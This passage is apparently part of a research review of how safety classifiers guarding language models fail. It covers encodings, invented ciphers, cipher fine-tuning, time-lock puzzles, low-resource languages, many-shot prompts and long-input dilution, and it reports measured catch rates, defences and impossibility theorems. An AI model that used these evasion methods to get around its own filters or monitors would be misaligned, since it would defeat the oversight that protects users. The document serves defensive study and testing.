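One milder alteration put invisible characters between the letters. The classifiers still blocked 83 and 71 of the harmful requests, but in about 8 and 7 cases out of 100, the probe detected harm in a request that the classifier let through. Those misses look more like coverage gaps, because the classifier had the information but didn't use it. Results for one classifier also may not hold for another. On one typographic change, Llama Guard blocked 85 requests and WildGuard blocked none.

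If a classifier can't read a standard encoding, an ordinary program can decode the text before classification. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) does this for Base64, which represents computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, because undecoded Base64 looks similar to harmless text to its classifier. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts decoders for Base64 and shifted alphabets, and a translator for Zulu, in front of LlamaGuard. Across ten equally common kinds of attack, this raised the share blocked by 18.58 percentage points, from 57.65%. The new components handled only three of the ten kinds, so if the other seven were unaffected, the average gain on those three was about 62 points.

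Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned LlamaGuard, mainly to catch attacks built on fixed templates. The fine-tuned version blocked 91.67% of attacks without any decoder. To reach that figure, it must have caught at least 72% of the coded and Zulu prompts, even if it caught every other attack. This might mean that the original misses were a coverage gap after all, but a classifier that had merely learned to flag anything coded could have scored just as well, because the 2,000 harmless prompts in the evaluation were ordinary instructions. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the classifier on harmless text in the same codes.

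Decoding can also help attacks succeed. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested it as a defence for models that accept images as well as text. With LlamaGuard-3 as the classifier, removing the decoding step cut the measure of attack success from 78 to 58. The decoder had been turning computer code, which LlamaGuard-3 already blocked, into prose that the classifier screened less well. With GuardReasoner-VL, removing the step raised the measure from 71 to 82. Developers therefore need to test a decoder with the classifier they use.

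### Codes agreed in the conversation

A decoder only handles the codes on its list, and users can invent new ones faster than anyone can list them. Replacing each letter of the alphabet with another, without using any letter twice, leaves 26 choices for A, 25 for B, and so on:

$$26! = 26\times25\times\cdots\times1 \approx 4\times10^{26}$$

Training data can't cover every possible letter-substitution alphabet. A program that checked a billion of them every second would need about 13 billion years to check them all, and letter substitution is only one kind of code.

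A large number of possible keys doesn't make a cipher unreadable, however. People solve newspaper cryptograms without trying every key, because the letters that replace common ones appear just as often. Models may be less reliable at this. In *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn languages from examples in a prompt, a model failed to undo an unknown letter substitution even when told to try. When the hidden language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, it consistently guessed English. The task was harder than a newspaper cryptogram because the model had to work out the language as well as the key.

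Sharma and colleagues avoid the counting problem by training their input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication, so the classifier doesn't have to decode anything. If a bakery customer explains a new alphabet and asks for the biscuit recipe in it, the explanation is in plain English and looks much the same whichever of the 4 × 10²⁶ alphabets the customer chose. If the classifier misses such an attempt, its training data has a coverage gap, which examples of people proposing codes might close.

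The output classifier is in a worse position because it receives the answer without the explanation of the code. For an invented code, this is a context gap, and a short answer may not contain enough text to work out the alphabet. The input classifier's training is meant to cover this weakness. An exchange classifier would receive both the explanation and the answer, though it might still be unable to apply the code.

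Evidence that the approach works is indirect. Sharma and colleagues included ciphers in their full set of test attacks, but they do not report a separate catch rate for coded requests or what this part of the training contributed. Some outside testers tried encoding schemes against the prototype, but in the most successful reports, testers relied mainly on innocuous rewording and very long answers. That is mildly encouraging, but the prototype also refused a large share of ordinary traffic.

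A language model converted coded text into plain English before each answer was scored. Without that step, a grader in this or any similar test might mistake a coded leak for harmless gibberish, and the test would undercount the attacks that escaped.

Blocking explanations of a code also stops some innocent uses, such as a parent making a secret alphabet for a treasure hunt. Harmless examples in training could teach the classifier to allow these uses, but attackers could then pretend to have the same purpose. Blocking explanations does nothing when none is needed, as when the code is standard or the model learned it earlier.

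### Codes taught through fine-tuning

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer could teach the model a private code this way, using examples that each look harmless. Later conversations would contain no proposal to use a code, so an input classifier trained to catch such proposals would have nothing to flag.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem called CIFR. It includes copies of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned for legitimate purposes, such as answering questions about proteins, and copies that had learned one of seven ciphers. The researchers trained a linear probe on the internal states of several of these models and held out three ciphers. Two resembled ciphers the probe had trained on, and the third came from a new family. The table shows the share of harmful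 coded prompts that each monitor caught.

| Monitor | Scrambled alphabet, familiar family | Message hidden in verse, familiar family | Cipher from a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the fine-tuned model's internal states | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model asked to judge its own input | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Separate frontier model told to look for codes | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
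| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The separate frontier model did well on visibly scrambled text but worse on verse that looked ordinary, and it caught only 45.8% on another verse cipher. The probe has an advantage because it works on the internal states of a model that has already learned the code, which largely removes the ability gap.

A probe trained only on plain text still did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers. Adding a single cipher family to its training data improved it dramatically, and adding more families helped further. So although no one can list every cipher, a classifier can learn something from a few that carries over to others, at least when it has access to the right internal states. By the retraining test, much of the original failure was due to a gap in training coverage.

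It isn't clear exactly what the probe learned. All the coded test prompts were harmful, because Youstra and colleagues did not define harmless use of the cipher-trained models. A probe that detected any coded text could have scored as well as one that recognised harm in it. This may be acceptable for a fine-tuning service, since few legitimate customers need a secret code, but the results should not be applied to a general chat service. The researchers also did not test attacks designed to fool the probe. They dropped two stronger ciphers from the benchmark because the model could not produce harmful answers in them, and they expect future models to learn more sophisticated ciphers.

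Another option is to inspect the fine-tuning job before anyone can use the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent examines the customer's data and questions the model before and after training. In one case, the agent learned a cipher from three training examples, asked both versions a coded question, and decoded the fine-tuned model's harmful reply. Across 260 audits, the best configuration detected 56.2% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate. This figure covers eight kinds of attack, some without ciphers, so it isn't directly comparable with the probe's results.

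### Blocking text that looks coded

A filter can also block coded text without decoding it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this by counting characters per token. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has single tokens for strings that were common in its training text. It breaks scrambled words, which are rare in that text, into shorter pieces. In one example, 613 characters of English took 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters each. When each letter was shifted along the alphabet, the same passage took 294 tokens, or about 2.1 each.

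Zychlinski and Kainan applied five encodings to about 20,000 English prompts. A simple threshold separated coded from ordinary text with more than 99% accuracy for each encoding and each of four tokenizers. The method needs neither the key nor a list of codes, so it doesn't matter how many alphabets are possible. Classifiers don't seem to learn this rule on their own. Zhang and colleagues found little sign that Llama Guard or WildGuard blocked text merely for looking encoded.

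However, the filter detects coded text, whether or not it is harmful, and the harmless prompts in this test were all ordinary English. The method confuses Chinese and Arabic with coded text unless it uses a second tokenizer to tell them apart. It probably also misses answers disguised in ordinary words, because they tokenize like any other prose.

Many of the false positives from flagging encoded text would affect programmers. They use Base64 to put images in web pages, attach files to emails and pass data between services, and they paste all of this into coding assistants. *SkillGate* (2026), a detector for malicious instruction files used by coding agents, wrongly flagged about 17 of 1,500 harmless files. About 13 of those, or nearly 0.9% of all the harmless files, were flagged mainly because of Base64 in code examples and API documentation. Instruction files differ from chats, but a rule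 with a similar false positive rate would be hard to fit within the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues set for ordinary chats.

Decoding standard encodings first would keep many of these users from being blocked, since the classifier could then judge the content. A filter could block only text that remains unreadable, but that would still catch encrypted data, compressed files and some random-looking identifiers. Whether that is acceptable depends on the service. The bakery would lose almost nothing by refusing unreadable text, while a coding assistant might become very irritating to use.

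### The argument from reversible codes

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a filter which judges the meaning of answers cannot work perfectly, even if it blocks everything that looks scrambled. They start from the reasonable requirement that if an answer is forbidden, so is any coded version the user can decode. They also assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which code the user has.

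Suppose a filter checks answers up to some maximum length, and it permits "We close at six on Fridays" but forbids "Use three teaspoons of ginger". There is a reversible code that swaps these two sentences and leaves every other text unchanged. A user who has that code can recover the forbidden sentence from the permitted one, so the filter must forbid both. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted sentence, so a consistent filter must permit either every answer up to that length or none.

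The proof is valid, but its standard is very strict. A filter must block a sentence if a user *might* have a code that makes it harmful, however unlikely that is. A filter that stops 99% of real leaks therefore fails just as one that stops none does. The proof also assumes that the filter doesn't know the code, so it doesn't rule out a filter that learns the code from the conversation.

Glukhov and colleagues say that their theorem does not rule out input filtering. They offer a separate argument for requests that contain programs, based on Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permitted. They acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited. Input filters can also block programs they can't assess, though this again burdens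 programmers.

A filter that blocks unreadable text will stop scrambled answers, but not the swap in the proof, which turns one readable sentence into another. Glukhov and colleagues note that very restrictive filters could avoid the problem by allowing only pre-approved text. The bakery could do this with a fixed list of replies about opening hours and prices, but it would then have little need for a language model.

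### Text that only a stronger model can decode

In the remaining case, the guarded model can decode a cipher that its classifier can't, and retraining the same classifier won't close that gap. On *CipherBank* (2025), a test of classical ciphers, the best model scored 45.14, and models trained to reason did much better than ordinary chat models. Those scores date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what current models can do. The advantage of reasoning models is more relevant here, because a guarded model may reason at length before it answers, while its classifier scores the text in a single pass. Youstra and colleagues also found that the gap between plain-text and cipher reasoning was smaller in larger models, which puts a small classifier at a further disadvantage.

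Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a gap in computing power can be enough to defeat an input filter. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One version asks for

$$f(n,r)=r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The solver has to square *r* over and over, *t* times, and as far as anyone knows, extra computers don't speed this up. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

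With *n* = 21, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5, squaring *r* five times and keeping the remainder after division by 21 each time gives 4, 16, 4, 16 and 4, so the answer is 4. Someone who knows that 21 is 3 × 7 can replace the exponent 2⁵ = 32 with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 12, which is 8. Then 2⁸ = 256, which also leaves 4 after division by 21. The shortcut saves little work here, but it saves nearly all of it when *t* is huge.

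Ball and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts for it such that a filter cannot tell those prompts from innocent ones. The harmful request sits behind a puzzle concealed in the seemingly random wording of a prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, and that it must accept nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent ones. The blind spot is structural, because more training examples wouldn't give the filter the computing time it lacks.

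The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that every model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues built theirs to look for hidden puzzles. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that security flaws that once seemed artificial have later led to real thefts. Zhang and colleagues report that Fairoze and others (2026) exploited a gap of this kind to defeat four production systems, which gives the concern some practical support.

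Blocking unreadable text would not protect the model in the theorem, because the adversarial prompts look like innocent ones. It might protect models that don't search for hidden messages unless told to, since the attacker would have to include visible instructions or odd-looking text. The proof doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, but Ball and colleagues point out that such a filter would be expensive and would itself need to be trustworthy.

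The theorem about prompts also doesn't rule out catching the answer. If the bakery's assistant solves a puzzle and then gives the recipe in plain English, an output classifier can flag it without solving anything. Ball and colleagues' second theorem is about outputs and holds even for filters that run longer than the model, but it concerns answers whose harmfulness is itself hidden behind a puzzle. Both theorems apply to filters outside the model. A classifier that uses the guarded model's internal states could benefit from decoding the model has already done, although the theorems don't guarantee that it would recognise the result.

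## Languages with little training data

A low-resource language has little text available for training a model. The number of speakers is a poor guide to this. Bengali has about 285 million native speakers, but *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counted it as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining.

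A request in a language with little training data can escape the classifier for the same reasons as an encoded request. The bakery could block scrambled text that its classifier couldn't read, but a developer can't do the same with a language that has millions of honest users.

### The first measurements

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages, translated GPT-4's answers back and sorted them by hand. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. Their best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of four low-resource languages. The share was 11% for four high-resource languages.

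Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages to build a test set called MultiJail. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 1% of the prompts in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. Adding a known English jailbreak raised the rate to 28% in English and 41% on average in the other nine languages.

Both studies tested the same version of GPT-4 in Bengali and got nearly the same result, 13.3% and 12.7%. Most of the large difference between their headline figures probably comes from the choice of languages and from counting any success out of four.

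Both studies measured whether the guarded model refused. Yong and colleagues explained the failures as mismatched generalization.

### Newer models and guards

Recent models are not always less safe in low-resource languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 16 models from five companies, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They varied the sampling settings to give 61 configurations and collected 1.9 million answers. GPT models often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages, including all 16 Grok configurations, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Grok's failure to understand the prompts explained little of this difference. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global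 Languages* (2026), a testing exercise with human annotators, safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area.

Separate guard classifiers vary more. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 of them on several test sets, and the table gives F1 scores for four. The mixed-language prompts switch languages within one request. The last column covers prompts that a model wrote directly in each language instead of translating them from English.

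| Guard | Languages supported | MultiJail | Mixed-language prompts | Prompts written in the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 8 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 9 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | 17 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 119 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The number of languages a guard supports is a poor predictor of its scores. Qwen3Guard supports by far the most languages but does worst on mixed-language prompts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had a model review the 315 MultiJail prompts, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. Guards lose points for correctly passing those prompts, so every guard's MultiJail score may be slightly too low.

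The low scores in the last column are weak evidence that translated training data doesn't prepare a guard for native writing. The prompts are based on local AI regulations, and many of the guards had probably never learned those rules. Another guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, received the relevant rule with each prompt and scored 0.85. Also, none of the 13 language settings is low-resource by most definitions.

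*UbuntuGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, reports that every family of guards it tested scored highest in English, and warns that English scores are a misleading guide to how well a guard will do in other languages.

### Where the gap arises

The first possible weakness is an ability gap. The language model that developers build the classifier from may be much worse at Welsh or Yoruba than the guarded model is.

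The model that writes the training examples can also fail in these languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard trained from a constitution in 46 languages. Its developers used large models to translate English examples, and more than 27% of one provider's Yoruba output was repetitive. A translator model also refused a request in Swahili, and because the filter looked for refusals in English, the refusal entered the training data as a harmless example.

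The HaloGuard team used another model to check whether each harmful example was still harmful after translation. In an Amharic trial, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review and a separate refusal filter had found accurate. The team switched off this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so some of the languages with the least reliable translations were also checked the least.

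Even a correct translation may not resemble what people type. HaloGuard's developers found that models tend to turn slang and terse messages into polished, formal prose, so they made the translator name the tone of each message before translating it. Human translators make mistakes too. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 MultiJail translations, and the raters found notable problems in 11%. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". In a training set, that sentence would still be labeled "harmful" and would teach the classifier to flag a harmless request.

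The last weakness is using the same threshold for every language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models' internal states and found that harmful and harmless requests are often still easy to separate in lower-resource languages. But the harmfulness scores are smaller, and the models refuse less often. Suppose the bakery blocks any answer that scores above 0.5. Recipe leaks score about 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Welsh, while harmless Welsh answers score about 0.1. The classifier scores the Welsh leaks higher than the harmless Welsh answers, but it misses every leak because they all fall below 0.5. A separate Welsh threshold of 0.25 would fix this without retraining.

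That study was about models' own refusals, and a separate classifier may behave differently. A probe on the guarded model's internal states seems more likely to have the same problem. In either case, plotting the scores by language is an easy first test.

### How SingGuard-NSFA spread its data over 133 languages

Translation is the usual way to add languages to a training set, and the original constitutional pipeline used it. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard both rely substantially on machine-translated English safety data. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes this stage in enough detail to show where the examples end up.

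The team finished its English data, then translated every example into Chinese. It also split the English examples in half. It translated each example in one half into one of 11 high-resource languages, chosen at random, and each example in the other half into one of 120 low-resource languages.

If the relabelling filters removed the same share from every language, the 935,000 or so requests that remained divide roughly as follows:

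| Language | Requests per language |
|---|---|
| English | 312,000 |
| Chinese | 312,000 |
| Each of 11 high-resource languages | 14,000 |
| Each of 120 low-resource languages | 1,300 |

The filters probably affected some languages more than others. A labelling model that reads a language badly will change more labels, as HaloGuard's checker did in Amharic, and so throw out more good examples. The surviving examples will tend to be the ones easiest for a model to read.

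The largest SingGuard classifier caught 98.6% of risky requests on the team's own test, but the team reports no scores by language. The test set was made the same way as the training data, so only about a sixth of it should be in the 120 low-resource languages. Even if every miss were in those languages, the miss rate there would be about 8%, so the classifier can't be failing across them in general. It could still raise many false alarms there. The reported precision and recall imply that it flagged 4.2% of harmless requests overall, and if all of those were in low-resource languages, the rate there would be about 25%. The classifier could also fail completely in one language without visibly changing the average.

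The same translation model produced both the training and the test data, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to that model's translations, and the test would not reveal this. The team adapted another test from public datasets and translated it with the same model. The scores on that test imply that the classifier flagged about a third of the harmless requests. The team warns that performance may drop in low-resource languages because the models that wrote and labelled the examples were trained mostly on English and Chinese.

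### Testing whether this is a coverage gap

The SingGuard team ran something close to the retraining test for a coverage gap on Llama Guard 3. They left the model unchanged and trained small classifiers on its internal states, using their multilingual data. With these classifiers, the share of risky requests caught rose from 53% to 94%. The internal states evidently already contained the information needed, which is evidence against an ability gap. But the implied false-positive rate also rose, from about 2% to 23%. The new data also covered unfamiliar risks as well as unfamiliar languages, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

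HaloGuard's developers say that before they added other languages, their classifier missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. The table shows the results after the change for a small version of the classifier and one about five times larger.

| Language group | Small: harmless flagged | Small: harmful missed | Large: harmless flagged | Large: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
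| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The language groups are narrower than their names suggest. The overall averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuard's public test set, in which "Indic" includes only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" only Thai. HaloGuard also reports an English false-positive rate of 4.3%, but on a different set of benchmarks.

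The coverage explanation fits most of the groups well, since the classifier misses few harmful prompts and flags harmless ones about as often as in English. It doesn't fit Hindi and Thai well. In those languages the classifier flags two thirds of harmless prompts, so it would catch most harmful ones even if it hadn't learned to tell the two apart.

HaloGuard's developers call this a coverage problem too, and blame the small share of harmful examples in the two groups' training data, but their own figures don't support that explanation. Harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the classifier did much better. Indic and European languages also average almost the same amount of data, about 1.3% of the training set per language.

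So more translations of the same kind might not help much in Hindi. The larger model flagged fewer harmless messages but missed more harmful ones. Raising the small model's threshold would have the same effect. A tester would do well to check the Hindi scores first. If harmful and harmless messages have clearly different scores, a new threshold may be enough. If they don't, the restatement test can show whether the underlying model understands Hindi well enough.

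HaloGuard's training data includes seven African languages, but its developers report no scores for any of them. An ability gap is most likely in these languages, and almost all the evidence for a coverage gap comes from languages with more training data.

### Languages outside the training set

No developer can train on every language, so a classifier's performance in new languages matters a great deal. Nemotron's F1 of 0.85 on MultiJail is encouraging, because its nine supported languages include only four of the ten in MultiJail. If it had caught no harmful prompts in the other six, its F1 would have been at most 0.57. To reach 0.85, it must have caught more than half of the harmful prompts in those six languages, even if it caught every one in the other four.

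*CREST* (2025) relies on this kind of transfer. It sorts 100 languages into clusters and trains a guard on one or two high-resource languages from each, 13 in all. The guard is meant to work in the other 87 without training data for them, but it probably works less well in a language that the underlying model was barely trained on, however similar that language is to others in its cluster.

Mixed-language and transliterated text is easier to overlook, because each language involved may be on the supported list. HaloGuard's translated examples are each in a single language, and its Hindi examples use only the Devanagari script. But many people type Hindi in Latin letters and mix in English words. A bakery customer might ask, "Biscuit mein kitna adrak daalte ho?" (How much ginger do you put in the biscuit?) HaloGuard's developers acknowledge that it only partly covers such text.

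Qwen3Guard's score drop from 0.77 to 0.56 on mixed-language text suggests that supporting many languages separately isn't enough. PolyGuard's score didn't drop, so mixing languages doesn't inherently cause the problem. A gap in the training data is a plausible cause, and adding mixed and transliterated examples, both harmful and harmless, would test this directly.

### Translating first and checking the answer

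Another fix is to translate each message into English and give the translation to an English classifier, as DecipherGuard did for Zulu. The classifier then needs only one language and one threshold. Translation systems cover many languages that guards don't. Yong and colleagues noted in 2023 that Meta's open translation model already supported 200 languages.

Translating messages into English before classifying them shifts the weakness in low-resource languages from the classifier to the translator. If "hot-wire a car" can become "warm a car" when translated from English, a harmful request can also look harmless after being translated into English. Translation adds cost and delay to every message, and the system must first identify the language, which is harder when a message is short or mixes several.

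Output classifiers face the same language problem as input classifiers, since a model usually answers in the language of the question. Translating the answer as well as the question gives the system a second chance to catch an attack. When Yong and colleagues translated GPT-4's harmful answers into English, many were coherent and on topic, so an English output classifier would have had plenty of content to classify. Streaming makes this harder because a translator often needs a whole sentence before it can start, so the system has to hold text back or risk showing it to the user unchecked.

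Sometimes an attack gets past the classifier but fails because the guarded model handles the language poorly. About two thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. It sometimes described the language of the request or mistook a computer "script" for a play. Even if a classifier missed those requests, the attacker got nothing useful. Testers should count such answers separately, because they are neither refusals nor escapes. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak test in African languages, recommends reporting the rates of unsafe and off-target answers together, since either can mislead on its own.

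This protection disappears as models improve. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini failed to understand only 0.32% of Javanese prompts and understood every prompt in the other languages they tested. The models tested in TukaBench still gave more off-target answers in African languages than in English, even to harmless prompts. If a developer upgrades the guarded model but keeps the old classifier, attacks that used to get past the classifier and produce only nonsense can become real escapes, so the developer needs to retest each language.

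### False positives by language

A classifier also fails when it wrongly blocks people who speak a small language, and careless translation of training data can cause this. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful examples but not of harmless ones. As a result, it treated non-Latin writing as a sign of harm and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly dangerous. Translating the harmless examples too reduced the problem, but the Hindi and Thai results show that some of it remained.

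Guarded models also refuse harmless prompts themselves. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, a Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, the highest rate in the test. The models tested in TukaBench often refused close to half of harmless prompts, but they did so in English too, so language isn't always the cause.

An overall false-positive limit gives speakers of small languages almost no protection. If a language makes up 0.1% of traffic and the classifier blocks half of its harmless messages, the overall rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. Developers need a separate limit for each language, or at least for each group of similar ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports how often models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in each language, including 16 languages left out of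 training.

Many test sets are too small to measure false-alarm rates reliably in low-resource languages. SingGuard's test set can contain at most about 47 harmless requests in each of these languages, so one false alarm changes a language's rate by about 2 percentage points.

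## Many-shot prompts and very long inputs

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If the prompt gives a few English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next word without any instruction. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker misuses this ability by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, then asking the real question. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that a handful of examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but hundreds consistently overcame its refusal training. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral showed the same trend.

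### The power law

The effect grows predictably with the number of examples, *n*. Averaged over many questions, the probability *P* of a particular harmful answer follows

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and approaches zero as the answer becomes certain. *C* sets the starting level, the exponent α sets how fast the left side falls as examples accumulate, and *K* is a floor. If *K* is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where *C* determines the intercept and α the steepness.

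Suppose the forbidden answer is just "three teaspoons" and *K* is zero. The table uses invented values of *C* and α to show the probability that the bakery's assistant gives this answer.

| Examples in the prompt | Original model (*C* = 8, α = 0.5) | Higher intercept (*C* = 16, α = 0.5) | Lower exponent (*C* = 8, α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
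| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 1.8% |

Doubling *C* makes the model look far safer on short prompts, but an attacker needs only four times as many examples to get back to the same probability. Lowering α doesn't help with the shortest prompts, but it helps much more with long ones.

Anil and colleagues found that refusal training, whether by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but left the exponent roughly unchanged. They then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, with the same result. The attack then needs more examples to succeed, which may be enough protection for a service that limits prompt length. But the limit also makes the service less useful, and the largest context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during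 2023.

The exponent is probably hard to change because harmless in-context learning follows the same kind of law as the attack. If both depend on the same mechanism, weakening it could also make the model worse at learning from legitimate examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents on many tasks, so a more capable model may be more vulnerable.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later got more encouraging results in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks followed by proper refusals. On three of their four test sets, adding examples to the prompt no longer made harmful answers more likely. On the fourth it still did, and they projected that the model would start giving harmful answers at around 32,000 tokens. It also helped to strip the user's text of the markers that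 separate user and assistant turns, and combining this with fine-tuning generally worked best.

The disagreement may come from the training lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on roughly the same lengths they tested. Their model could process only 8,192 tokens, so their experiment doesn't show whether the protection would hold in a much longer prompt.

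Anil and colleagues also tried putting a warning before and after the prompt. In one category of harmful request, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. They had not yet measured how the warning affected ordinary use.

### Why an output classifier can still catch the answer

All of these defences try to stop the guarded model from answering. If they fail, an output classifier can still catch the harmful answer, because a many-shot prompt leaves it in plain text. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks their output classifier mitigates, and found no many-shot attacks among the successful ones in their bug bounty. Participants reported trying prompts with a few examples, but the prototype's high refusal rate makes the lack of successful many-shot attacks only moderately strong evidence.

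Input classifiers vary widely in how well they catch many-shot prompts, though these should also be easy to detect because they are full of openly harmful text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested six open guard models on 320 such prompts. PolyGuard and the strict setting of Qwen3Guard caught almost all of them, Llama Guard 3 caught 75%, and YuFeng-XGuard caught only 11%.

YuFeng-XGuard gave no readable verdict for 88% of the prompts because it followed the pattern in the examples. A system that blocked every request with an unreadable verdict would have stopped about 99% of these attacks. With this guard, the rule would also block few harmless documents, since only 0.2% of the longest inputs in another test produced unreadable output. WildGuard's output was unreadable for 40% of those inputs, so the same rule would make it block many harmless documents.

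### A weak signal in a long input

A short harmful passage inside a large codebase or report poses a different problem for a classifier than a many-shot prompt, which is harmful nearly throughout. Chen and colleagues placed texts already labelled harmful or harmless among Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 guard models, some at two levels of strictness. On average, the share of harmful texts caught fell from 76% to 25% as the length increased.

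| Guard | Harmful caught, 256 words | Harmful caught, 4,096 words | Harmful caught, 32,768 words | Harmless flagged, 256 words | Harmless flagged, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84% | 81% | 69% | 19% | 20% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 14.5% | 8% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 16% | 43% |

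WildGuard's last figures are partly due to its unreadable outputs, which count as errors on both harmful and harmless texts. PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard flagged fewer harmful and harmless texts as the input grew. A lower threshold for long inputs might catch some of the harmful texts they missed, so developers could start by plotting scores against length.

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues filled other inputs with repeated copies of the harmful text. The average catch rate fell by only 18 percentage points, compared with 51 when the filler was harmless. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution. When a language model classifies an input, it divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to one. As the filler grew, the harmful passage's share shrank by a factor of three to five.

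An ability gap doesn't explain these misses well, since the guards recognise many of the same passages in short inputs. They could be a coverage gap, because developers train guards almost entirely on short text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) ran the retraining test on probes that use Gemini's internal states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long harmless inputs in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code.

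| How the probe combines its token scores | Long inputs in training | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by attention | No | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Average weighted by attention | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | No | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single-token scores | No | 0.4% | 7.8% |

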